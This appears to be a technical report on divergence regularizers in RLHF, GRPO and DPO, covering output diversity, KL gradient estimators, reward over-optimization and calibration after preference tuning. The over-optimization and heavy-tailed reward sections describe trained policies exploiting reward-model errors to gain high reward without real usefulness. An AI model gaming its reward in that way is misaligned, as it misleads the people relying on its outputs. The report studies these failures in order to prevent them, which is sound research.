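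The gap was widest when Li and colleagues gave the SQL-trained models mathematics problems. The initial model averaged 60.4% across six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, compared with 61.0% for forward KL and 48.5% for reverse KL. Here reverse KL did worse than training without a penalty, which scored 52.6%.

When they trained on mathematics instead, forward KL scored higher than reverse KL on the multi-attempt average, by 4.8 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen, and about one point higher on average accuracy per attempt. They also built a model that answered SQL questions in five styles. After training with reverse KL, it gave most of its answers in one style, while training with forward KL preserved considerably more of the styles.

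The Jensen-Shannon results depend heavily on the weight. At 0.01, the weight used for reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon scored 68.1% on BIRD with 16 samples, lower than both reverse KL and no penalty. Li and colleagues used the textbook definition, which has a quarter of KL's curvature near the reference model, so a weight of 0.04 would be closer to reverse KL's strength. At 0.05 it scored 70.9% on BIRD and 83.8% on Spider, behind forward KL on both. It beat forward KL on BIRD only at 0.2. Li and colleagues also tested other weights for reverse KL and found that above 0.02 it learned the task no better than DAPO.

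The larger difficulty is that the penalties acted on different data. The reverse KL penalty used the policy's current answers to every prompt, including those the model still had to learn. The forward KL penalty used stored correct answers and applied only to mastered prompts. When Li and colleagues kept the Jensen-Shannon penalty at a weight of 0.2 but applied it alongside the reward on all the prompts, the 16-sample score rose from 72.4% to 76.6% on BIRD and from 84.1% to 90.3% on Spider, while single-answer accuracy on BIRD fell from 62.8% to 57.4%. Changing which prompts the penalty covered moved the Spider score by 6 points, more than the gap between forward and reverse KL.

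### What a "reverse KL" baseline optimizes

The reverse KL baseline may not have been reverse KL in the usual sense. Li and colleagues followed the standard GRPO implementation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty commonly used there, which is q − log q − 1 for each generated token, where q is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The penalty's gradient, averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, is that of forward KL, the mismatch Vojnovic and Yun identified.

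If the baseline used this penalty, both methods applied a forward KL to next-token probabilities, but on different answers. The baseline applied it only to answers that the policy still produced. The stored answers in DPH-RL also included openings and solution methods that the policy had stopped using, where a penalty on the policy's own samples has no effect. The experiment may therefore have tested the source of the samples more than the direction of KL.

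Yao and colleagues identify a second problem with this penalty: it ignores the effect of a token on everything that follows. Suppose an opening word adds 0.1 to the log-ratio between policy and reference model, but leads to a continuation that adds another 5. The usual penalty charges the opening word only for its own 0.1. The true gradient of reverse KL charges it for all 5.1, because a different opening would have avoided the later cost as well. Their correction adds up the log-ratios from each token to the end of the answer, then combines the total with the reward signal:

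weight on token i = advantage − β · Σ_{j ≥ i} log( π(token j) / π_ref(token j) ),

where the advantage measures how much better the answer scored than others to the same prompt. On mathematics problems, the corrected method improved the 16-sample score in their main large-model experiment. It also kept entropy higher and the policy closer to the reference model than the usual penalties did. So a method based on reverse KL preserved more diversity once its gradient matched the stated objective.

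GRPO also makes the strength of the penalty depend on the prompt, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Yao and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong rewards, this multiplies the reward signal by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. As groups grow large, the multiplier approaches 2 at p = 50% and about 10 at p = 99%. The same β is therefore about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on a prompt the model solves 99% of the time than on one it solves half the time.

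### Moving the reference point

In another 2026 experiment, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues) kept the same divergence but changed the distribution it measures from. It penalises distance from both the initial model π₀, with weight αβ, and the current policy π_t, with weight (1 − α)β. (This α is a mixing weight, unrelated to the alpha divergences.) Both terms average over the new policy's answers, so they are reverse KL in this report's terminology, although the paper calls them forward KL. Together they equal a single penalty on distance from a blend of the two models, proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), which changes during training.

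On a test of helpfulness, adding the second penalty to PPO raised its win rate against the initial model from 80.9% to 88.4%, with another language model as judge. Part of this gain may come from a weaker pull towards the initial model. If training continues until the policy stops changing, π and π_t are equal, and the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( A(y)/(αβ) ),

where A(y) is the answer's advantage. This has the same form as the ordinary reverse KL target, but with αβ in place of β. He and colleagues ran ablations around α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, and those values give an effective weight of only 0.005. When they set α to zero and so removed the initial model altogether, answers became unnecessarily long and 8% never reached an end marker.

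They also compared two ways of fitting the same dual-penalty objective. One used reinforcement learning, and its reward collapsed during training. The other, derived from a forward KL fit to the target, sampled answers from the current policy and trained on them with weights that favored high rewards. It was more stable and reached higher rewards. This supports using forward KL to fit the policy even when the regularizer is reverse KL, but the comparison did not measure diversity.

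### What carries over to preference data

The gains in Li and colleagues' experiments depend partly on the tasks having checkable answers. All correct solutions to such tasks earn the same reward, so rehearsing old ones helps the policy stay near its target. In preference training, rewards differ between answers, so rehearsing everything the reference model used to write would work against the reward and could preserve bad answers along with unpopular ones.

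Preference data also has no obvious equivalent of a mastered prompt. A developer could keep answers that a reward model scores above some threshold, but any bias in that model would affect which answers the policy rehearses. An answer that 20% of people prefer might well fall below the threshold. The many-attempts score doesn't suit preference data either, because one success in 16 samples has no clear meaning when people disagree about which answer is best.

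Drawing the forward KL samples from the reference model does transfer to preference training. It avoids the rare, very large updates that held back forward KL in Go and colleagues' experiments, where the samples came from the policy. It is also close to established practice. Li and colleagues compare their method to the RLHF recipe of Ouyang and colleagues, one version of which mixed updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage to prevent forgetting. The benefit on unrelated tasks is therefore the part of Li and colleagues' result most likely to appear in preference training too.

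The flaw that Yao and colleagues found in GRPO's penalty matters less for older RLHF systems. Those usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward before PPO calculates how good each token was, so the calculation for an earlier token already includes the penalties on later ones.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the divergence in preference tuning, every run should start from the same reference model, use the same preference data and apply the penalty to the same prompts. If the penalties use samples from different sources, as forward and reverse KL naturally do, another run should change the source but keep the divergence the same. Researchers should also publish the exact formula for f, since definitions of the Jensen-Shannon divergence differ by a factor of two.

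The most informative design is to train models with each divergence at several regularization strengths (β), plot diversity against quality, and compare the divergences at equal quality. Human judges or a reward model not used in training should measure quality. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough, because a model can rank two given answers correctly and still write poor ones. Diversity measures should cover differences in meaning among acceptable answers, since wording can vary while the ideas stay the same.

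Two baselines would make such curves easier to interpret. The reference model shows how much diversity there was to keep, and the reverse KL model sampled at higher temperatures shows whether retraining achieves anything that changing the sampling settings would not. Experiments also need several random seeds, because Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β end at different distances from the reference model. A larger β may not preserve more diversity, since Kirk and colleagues found the opposite with PPO.

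Wang and colleagues held the data and the training method fixed but reported diversity at only one setting per divergence, and accuracy differed greatly between those settings. They could have reported more settings with little extra work. For a separate calibration experiment, they trained the same Pythia model on the same HH data with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 for each divergence, and sampling from those models would have given three points per divergence. Slocum and colleagues plotted quality against diversity but used a single β. Li and colleagues varied the weight for two of their penalties, but their forward and reverse KL runs differed in both prompts and samples.

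## What goes wrong in practice when the divergence is changed?

The regularizer's main purpose is to limit the damage when the reward model is wrong, and a divergence chosen for diversity may do this less well than reverse KL. For instance, forward KL keeps more of the answers that few people prefer, but it also lets a one-in-a-million answer dominate the model's output if the reward model scores it highly. Changing the divergence can also destabilise training, and commonly used code for one divergence optimizes a different one.

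### Why a KL penalty can fail to stop over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimization in their summaries. After a certain amount of optimization, the reward model's scores stop tracking what people like. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak a penalty to prevent this.

A reward model learns from answers like those the reference model writes, so its error is small on average over those answers. If the trained policy gives an answer u times as often, any error on that answer counts u times as much. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the total:

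average error under the policy ≤ √(average of u²) · √(average squared error),

where both averages on the right run over the reference model's answers. The average of u² is exactly 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared penalty directly limits how much the reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves. KL grows only with log u. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under reverse KL can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000. Adding chi-squared to the penalty lowers that limit to roughly 11.

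χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log u in the loss with u + log u, where u is the ratio of the model's probability for an answer to the reference model's. This corresponds to a penalty of ½(u − 1)² + u log u, a mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL. The KL term is needed because chi-squared alone can set an answer's probability to zero, which breaks DPO's derivation.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, while DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof for χPO assumes the model can represent the ideal policy, and the error bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β also depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. DPO with an added supervised loss on the reference model's answers, a popular remedy, does not achieve the same guarantee as χPO.

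The proof also assumes that both answers in every pair came from the reference model, which is often untrue of public preference datasets. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose an alternative that doesn't require knowing where the answers came from. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them pessimistically, favoring answers on which the policies agree.

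### A rare answer may be a mistake or a discovery

A small example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues shows the benefit and the drawback of the stronger penalty. It uses 1,000 comparisons and a prompt with four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer 50% of the time, a bad one 49.9%, and two rare answers 0.05% each. The safe answer has a true reward of 0.5. One rare answer is excellent, with a reward of 1, while the bad answer and the other rare answer have a reward of 0.

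There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The reward model then has no way to tell which of them is the excellent one, and it may guess wrong. The table shows how often the best policy gives the safe answer after a wrong guess:

| Penalty | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 98.8% | 99.4% | 95.7% | 87.4% |
| Reverse KL | practically 0 | 4.3% | 86.6% | 94.1% |
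| Forward KL | 2% | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |

At β = 0.05, the policy trained with reverse KL gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 before training. The policy trained with the mixed penalty gives that answer 0.5% of the time and averages a true reward of 0.50.

The same β does not make different penalties equally strong, though, and reverse KL does nearly as well when β is about 0.145. The mixed penalty's advantage here is mostly that it still works when β is badly chosen. Huang, Zhan and colleagues constructed a harder case in which DPO fails at every value of β. Forward KL does badly even after tuning, and no β raises the probability of its safe answer above about 65%, because it penalizes raising the probability of a rare answer so weakly.

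Suppose instead that the reward model's high score had been correct. With reverse KL at β = 0.05, the tuned model would give the excellent answer 96% of the time, for an average reward of 0.98. With the mixed penalty, it would still give that answer only 0.5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.50. The mixed penalty depends only on how rare the answer was, so it limits a good rare answer as much as a bad one.

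The lowest probability the mixed penalty allows falls exponentially as β shrinks, just as under reverse KL, so the penalty doesn't compensate by protecting answers that score poorly. Although chi-squared guards against unreliable rewards, it is therefore a poor choice for anyone whose main aim is diversity.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Reverse KL can fail even when the policy stays extremely close to the reference model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Some policies then get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but are no more useful than it.

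For example, suppose the probability that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³, so a reward above a million occurs once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that produces such answers once in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before gains at least 10 in average reward, yet its reverse KL is only about 0.0003. If the reward had an exponential tail instead, gaining 10 this way would require a KL of about 10, however extreme the reward.

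This policy's forward KL divergence is even smaller, at 0.00001. A chi-squared penalty does stop the policy, because by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, any policy that gains 10 in average reward under this distribution has a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. This protection holds whenever the reference model's rewards have finite variance, and can fail when they don't.

It isn't clear that real reward models behave this way. When Kwa and colleagues scored sampled answers with two open reward models, the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have had a KL of about 13, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. Training might also never find a policy that exploits a heavy tail, since it has to sample the extreme answers before it can reinforce them.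 Capping the reward removes the problem.

They conclude more broadly that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards, and that the shape of the reward errors also matters.

### When DPO's penalty stops working

DPO has a different weakness, which appears when the labels for a pair all point the same way. Let h be the log of the winner's ratio π/π_ref minus the log of the loser's. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the DPO loss is lowest when

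β · h = log( p/(1 − p) ).

At p = 80%, the right side is 1.39, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. At 100%, the loss has no minimum because a larger h always lowers it, whatever the value of β. The loser's ideal probability is therefore zero, and the penalty no longer affects the optimum, but β still affects how fast the policy moves and so where it is when training stops.

Unanimous labels are common because datasets often record a single choice for each pair. Even if 20% of people would have chosen B, the training data may show only that A won. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO and related methods for treating such labels as certain when human judgments vary. Similar pairs with opposite labels can partly offset the problem, because one network has to fit them all.

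Switching to another divergence in f-DPO changes the path training takes, although it doesn't restore a finite optimum. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, β is 0.1, and training stops when the policy's implied preference for A reaches 99%. Under reverse KL, the odds against the policy giving B are then about 10²⁰ to one, while under forward KL it still gives B about 1% of the time.

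Azar and colleagues proposed a more direct fix, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss as

loss = (β · h − ½)².

The average of this loss over labels is lowest at β · h = p − ½, so h cannot exceed 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, 0.7% of the answers are still B even if every label favors A. The survey also reports that in Azar and colleagues' synthetic experiment, DPO could overfit in a way that IPO avoided.

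The gap between winner and loser can grow even as both become less likely, and the lost probability then goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* shows that DPO's optimum can give high probability to tokens that no labeler preferred. The same problem occurs in the four-answer example, where DPO at β = 0.05 cuts the safe answer from 50% to 4%, although labelers prefer it to the only other answer in the data about 62% of the time.

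### Two halves of a gradient

In reinforcement learning, the program estimates the divergence from sampled answers. Three estimates are in common use. With u = π(y)/π_ref(y) for an answer y sampled from the policy, they are:

- k1 = log u
- k2 = ½ (log u)²
- k3 = 1/u − 1 + log u

John Schulman introduced k2 and k3 as alternatives to k1, the plain log-ratio log u, where u is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The average of k1 over the policy's answers is the reverse KL by definition. k3 adds the term 1/u − 1, which averages to zero, so k3 also averages to the reverse KL, usually with less noise. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL.

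A good estimate of the divergence can still give a bad estimate of its gradient. The policy affects the average in two ways, through the value k of each sample and through how often each sample occurs:

∇ average(k) = average(∇k) + average(k · ∇log π).

A program that adds k to the loss and differentiates it gets only the first half. A program that subtracts k from the reward gets only the second, because reinforcement learning treats rewards as fixed numbers. Here is what the first half comes to for k3. The derivative of 1/u is −(π_ref/π) · ∇log π, and the derivative of log u is ∇log π, which averages to zero. That leaves

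average(∇k3) = −Σ π(y) · (π_ref(y)/π(y)) · ∇log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y).

The policy's own probabilities have cancelled, and the result is the gradient of KL(reference || policy), the forward KL. This is how GRPO's penalty came to have the forward KL gradient that Vojnovic and Yun noticed. The same calculation gives the other cases:

| Estimate | Gradient when added to the loss | Gradient when subtracted from the reward |
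|---|---|---|
| k1 | zero on average | reverse KL |
| k2 | reverse KL | not that of any divergence |
| k3 | forward KL | reverse KL minus forward KL |

Tang and Munos (2025) call the forward KL effect "completely incidental" in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. k3 includes the term 1/u − 1 only to reduce noise, and multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimate of reverse KL correct on average. But when k3 is differentiated in the loss, the term supplies all the regularization. Halving it therefore halves the penalty's strength, and removing it leaves k1, which does not regularize when used in the loss.

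On whole answers, the penalty is a forward KL only for each next token, since the policy still writes the openings.

### Does the wrong gradient matter?

Tang and Munos found that the effect of using k3 as a loss depends on how far the policy is from the model it is compared with. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, once with the k3 loss and once with a correct reverse KL gradient. Both runs reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policies are close. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which was much further from it at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL between the two models, while k3 reduced it only slightly.

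A comparison of forward and reverse KL in lightly trained models may find no difference, even if the code is correct. The test did not cover long reinforcement learning runs, where the policy can move much further.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1:

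- **k1 in the reward**, the method of early RLHF systems, was stable.
- **k1 in the loss** was unstable at several values of β. When it was stable, it performed much like training without a penalty, as the zero in the table implies.
- **k3 in the reward** led to partial or complete collapse at every β.
- **k3 in the loss**, GRPO's method, was stable.

They attribute the collapses to high bias and noise, but the table suggests a more specific cause. With k3 in the reward, the update lowers reverse KL but raises forward KL, which has no upper limit and grows fastest when the policy stops giving answers that the reference model gives. Near the reference model, the two effects cancel, leaving almost no penalty.

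Of the two stable methods, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its average relative gains over GRPO's method, k3 in the loss, were 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama on mathematics tests, and 19% and 4% on science tests unlike the training data. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full reverse KL gradient. This too beat k3 in the loss alone, which supports the explanation based on gradients.

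Better accuracy did not come with more diversity. Qwen's entropy was lower with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, as one might expect if k3 in the loss is really a forward KL penalty. But Yao and colleagues found that correcting the gradient kept entropy higher, even though their correction has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward. The experiments used different training setups, and neither experiment explains why the results differ.

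These gradients assume that the answers come from the current policy, but programs often take several update steps on one batch, so the answers come from a slightly older version. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that each sample must then be weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. GRPO leaves this weight out of its KL term. Their corrected method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics, but it also clipped large weights and updated the reference model during training, so the correction may not explain the whole gain.

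### Why PPO became unstable with other divergences

The same two halves help explain why Wang and colleagues had trouble building PPO baselines for f-DPO. The usual PPO method, which subtracts the penalty from the reward, worked with reverse KL but made training unstable with forward KL and Jensen-Shannon.

They blame the size of the penalties. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward is still to come, and large swings in the penalty make the prediction hard to learn. If the policy samples a token whose probability is a hundredth of what it is under the reference model, the reverse KL term changes the reward by 4.6β, the Jensen-Shannon term by about 64β, and the forward KL term by about 460β.

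The update also goes in the wrong direction. These two penalties lower the reward when the policy samples a neglected token, so PPO makes that token even rarer. The missing half of the gradient would have more than reversed this effect. Reverse KL avoids this problem because its missing half averages to zero. Putting a forward KL penalty in the PPO reward to preserve diversity therefore makes the policy drop neglected tokens faster.

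Wang and colleagues solved the instability by taking the penalty out of the reward and minimizing it as a separate loss. On the film-review task, this version reached higher reward at a given divergence for forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the alpha divergences. f-DPO did better than PPO with either form of the penalty.

The fix can also produce the wrong gradient. The PPO experiments used a formula to estimate each divergence from samples, and for reverse KL this formula is k3. If a program simply differentiates the formula on the policy's own samples, the loss labelled "reverse KL" has the gradient of forward KL. The loss labelled "forward KL" has the gradient of half the average squared log-ratio over the reference model's answers. A program can get the intended forward KL by training on samples from the reference model, as Li and colleagues did.

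### What developers do now

Few developers have responded to these problems by switching to a different divergence. Most either keep some form of KL penalty or drop the penalty. A KL penalty is still standard in preference training with a learned reward model. Early systems put k1 in the reward, while many newer ones follow GRPO and put k3 in the loss. These newer systems nominally use reverse KL but apply a token-level forward KL. Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward as the default and list the settings that produce it in three popular training libraries.

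In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, many projects have dropped the KL penalty. DAPO argued that dropping it lets the model explore further and saves memory, since the reference model no longer has to run alongside the policy. Olmo 3 also left it out, and the open library Prime-RL appears to have removed it entirely. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty performed best.

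Dropping the penalty can destabilize asynchronous training, in which an older copy of the policy generates the answers to save time. Shah and colleagues trained on a number puzzle with answers from copies 5 to 20 steps old. They found that training was unstable without a penalty and stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even at β = 0.005. Periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy can close the gap between training with and without a penalty, and it lets the policy keep moving away from its starting point.

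Without a KL penalty, PPO and GRPO still use clipping, which limits the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update. But the limit is relative to a recent version of the policy, so many small updates can still move it arbitrarily far from the original model. Clipping also does nothing to restore answers the policy has stopped giving.

The case for dropping the penalty is much weaker in preference training than in training with a correctness checker. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has bounded rewards and usually makes fewer mistakes than a learned reward model. A reward model can misjudge any answer unlike its training data, and without a penalty, training can push the policy toward such answers.

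## Why do preference-tuned models become overconfident, and does the divergence matter?

A language model's confidence can mean either its token probability or its verbal confidence. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to an answer, which researchers read directly from the model or estimate from how often it repeats the answer across samples. Verbal confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. The two can differ, and preference training can inflate each for a different reason. Papers define expected calibration error (ECE) slightly differently, so the figures below are best compared within a study.

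### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known example is in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the ECE of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 before preference training to 0.074 after it. That is about a tenfold increase, but an average gap of seven percentage points is still modest. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also found a modest gap for GPT-4 on US medical licensing questions. Answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 answers with about the same probability were right only 55% of the time.

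A year before the GPT-4 report, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. In a quick extra experiment, they tested an assistant trained from the same models with RLHF. Its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

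In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities too. They then compared token probabilities with verbal confidence in several chat models. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share of the most common one. For verbal confidence, they asked the model for either one guess or four, with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE on SciQ, a set of school science questions.

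| Confidence measure | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, from samples | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.266 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.189 |
| Verbal, one guess | 0.234 | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Verbal, four guesses | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.105 |

Asking for four guesses helped far more on these questions than asking for one, which helped little. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, four guesses cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.445 to 0.198, which is still poor. A chat model can therefore contain useful information about its own uncertainty that its sampled answers don't reflect.

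### Evidence that RLHF is not always to blame

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, which tracked token probabilities through each stage of training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions, then applied PPO for three epochs. Calibration worsened as instruction tuning went on, but PPO did not make it significantly worse.

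Instruction tuning on Alpaca, a dataset written by a GPT model, harmed calibration more than tuning on an equal amount of OpenAssistant data, which volunteers wrote. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Alpaca examples are too alike, and when they mapped both datasets by meaning, Alpaca's examples formed tighter clusters. This resembles the Olmo results, where narrow supervised data caused much of the loss of diversity before preference training began.

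Their finding about PPO is weaker evidence than it first appears. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In the same study, LoRA also prevented most of the damage from instruction tuning, so it may explain the PPO result better than anything about RLHF does. The starting model had already lost calibration, and GPT-4 rather than people ranked the answers. They also measured confidence only on single tokens, such as an option letter or the first token of a name.

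A later comparison suggests that preference training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It measured confidence in an answer's meaning, counting different wordings of the same answer together. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Pretrained models were well calibrated on this measure even at a billion parameters or fewer.

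Recent models are still overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO was markedly overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested models of several families and sizes on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. All of them had an ECE above 0.3, mostly because they were highly confident in wrong answers. Hard questions leave more room for overconfidence than easy ones, so comparing this figure with GPT-4's 0.074 on MMLU doesn't show that models have become worse.

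### How a small β produces overconfidence

Suppose a model gets 100 questions it cannot tell apart. Each has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right for 60 of the questions. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text that actually follows. This average is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, which is the calibrated probability. Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probabilities minimises it.

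Now suppose labelers who know the facts compare the two answers. They choose A on 60 questions and B on 40, so the Bradley-Terry reward for A is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under reverse KL, the target policy's odds in favor of A are

(0.6/0.4) · e^(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 0.1 the odds of A are 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, so the policy gives A 98.9% of the time. A is still right for only 60% of the questions, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 39 points.

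Tuning did improve accuracy, from 52% for the reference model, which sampled A 60% of the time and B 40%, to nearly 60% for the tuned policy. Always giving the likelier answer earns the most reward, and the objective has no term for whether the probabilities match the facts. If labelers had instead preferred a popular misconception 60% of the time, the same formula would have raised the misconception's probability to 98.9%.

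Even with β = 1, A's probability is 69% rather than 60%. The reference model already reflects that A is usually right, so adding the reward counts that evidence twice. Keeping A's probability below 65% would require a β of at least 1.9.

The other divergences also make the policy overconfident, to different degrees. These are the target probabilities for A at β = 0.1, with the generators used earlier:

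| Regularizer | Probability of A | Excess over accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 100% | 40 points |
| Jensen-Shannon | 99.6% | 40 points |
| Reverse KL | 98.9% | 39 points |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 95.0% | 35 points |
| Forward KL | 91.5% | 31 points |

Forward KL does best, but reverse KL gives the same 91.5% when its β is about 0.21. As with diversity, this ranking holds only when the divergences are compared at the same β, and with two possible answers they do equally well at the same reward.

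DPO can worsen overconfidence when labels are unanimous, because its loss then has no minimum. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the results for the Mistral lineage to the loss, since pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use proper losses and DPO does not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning: supervised training promotes calibration by fitting the frequencies in the data, while PPO, GRPO and DPO degrade calibration by exploiting the reward.

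A proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration either, as the damage from training on Alpaca shows. The loss rewards calibration only on the training data, and a model that closely fits a small, repetitive dataset can become overconfident on other data.

### Why one temperature can repair it

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so sampling at a temperature of 1 + 1/β, which is 11 when β = 0.1, restores the reference model's odds.

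The same temperature corrects every question, however certain the model was, as long as reward differences are proportional to the reference model's log-odds. In a second group of questions, where A is right 80% of the time and labelers choose it 80% of the time, reverse KL raises the odds of A from 4 to 4¹¹, and a temperature of 11 brings them back to 4. Zhang and colleagues' familiarity bias also raises the odds to a fixed power, in this case 1 + w/β.

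This is a plausible explanation for what Kadavath and colleagues saw. It also fits a result they mention, that earlier RLHF models had scored much like a pretrained model sampled at a lower temperature on tests of gender bias. But their temperature correction of 2.5 is far below 11, which suggests that training stopped well short of its target or that the reward followed the model's own probabilities only loosely.

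Other divergences lack this property. Forward KL at β = 0.1 raises confidence from 60% to 91.5% in the first group and from 80% to 98.6% in the second. Reversing this takes a temperature of 5.9 for the first group and 3.1 for the second. If a developer applied 5.9 to both, the model's confidence would be 67% on questions it gets right 80% of the time. So forward KL may produce less overconfidence at a given β but still leave an error that is harder to correct afterwards.

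Multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter are the ideal case for adjusting the temperature. Each answer is one token, so raising the temperature directly lowers the model's confidence in its top answer. The top answer doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

Calibration is harder to correct for longer answers. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can word one answer in many ways, such as "Washington" or a full sentence naming him as the first US president, which divides the probability among the wordings. Temperature also acts on each token separately. Suppose one answer has a probability of 50% and two others, which share a different first token, have 25% each. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers would give 41%, 29% and 29%. Applying it token by token would change nothing, because every choice between tokens is already an even split.

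Tian and colleagues estimated confidence as the share of ten samples that agreed, then rescaled it with a temperature. Rescaling cannot lower the estimate when all ten samples agree, because their formula leaves 100% unchanged at any temperature. For ChatGPT, rescaling reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA only from 0.451 to 0.317.

Adjusting the temperature also fails if training changes which answers are more probable. If the reward model scores a wrong answer far enough above the right one, training will make the wrong answer more probable, and no temperature can reverse that.

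### A theorem that links divergence to calibration

Wang and colleagues offered a more direct argument for choosing the divergence carefully. Their theorem says that for two policies and any f-divergence with a strictly convex f, the difference in ECE has an upper limit that shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For KL, the limit is

ECE(tuned) − ECE(reference) ≤ average over prompts of 2 · √(2 · KL).

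If the reference model is well calibrated and the tuned policy stays close enough to it, the tuned policy should be well calibrated too. "Beyond Reverse KL" uses this to argue for f-DPO, which performed about as well as PPO while diverging less from the reference model.

The theorem is useful only when the policy is very close to the reference model. ECE cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information once 2√(2 · KL) reaches 1, which happens when KL is 1/8 in natural-log units. For a 100-token answer, a KL of 1/8 means that the policy makes each token of its own answers about 0.1% more probable, on average, than the reference model does. To guarantee that ECE rises by less than 0.1, the KL would have to be below 0.00125.

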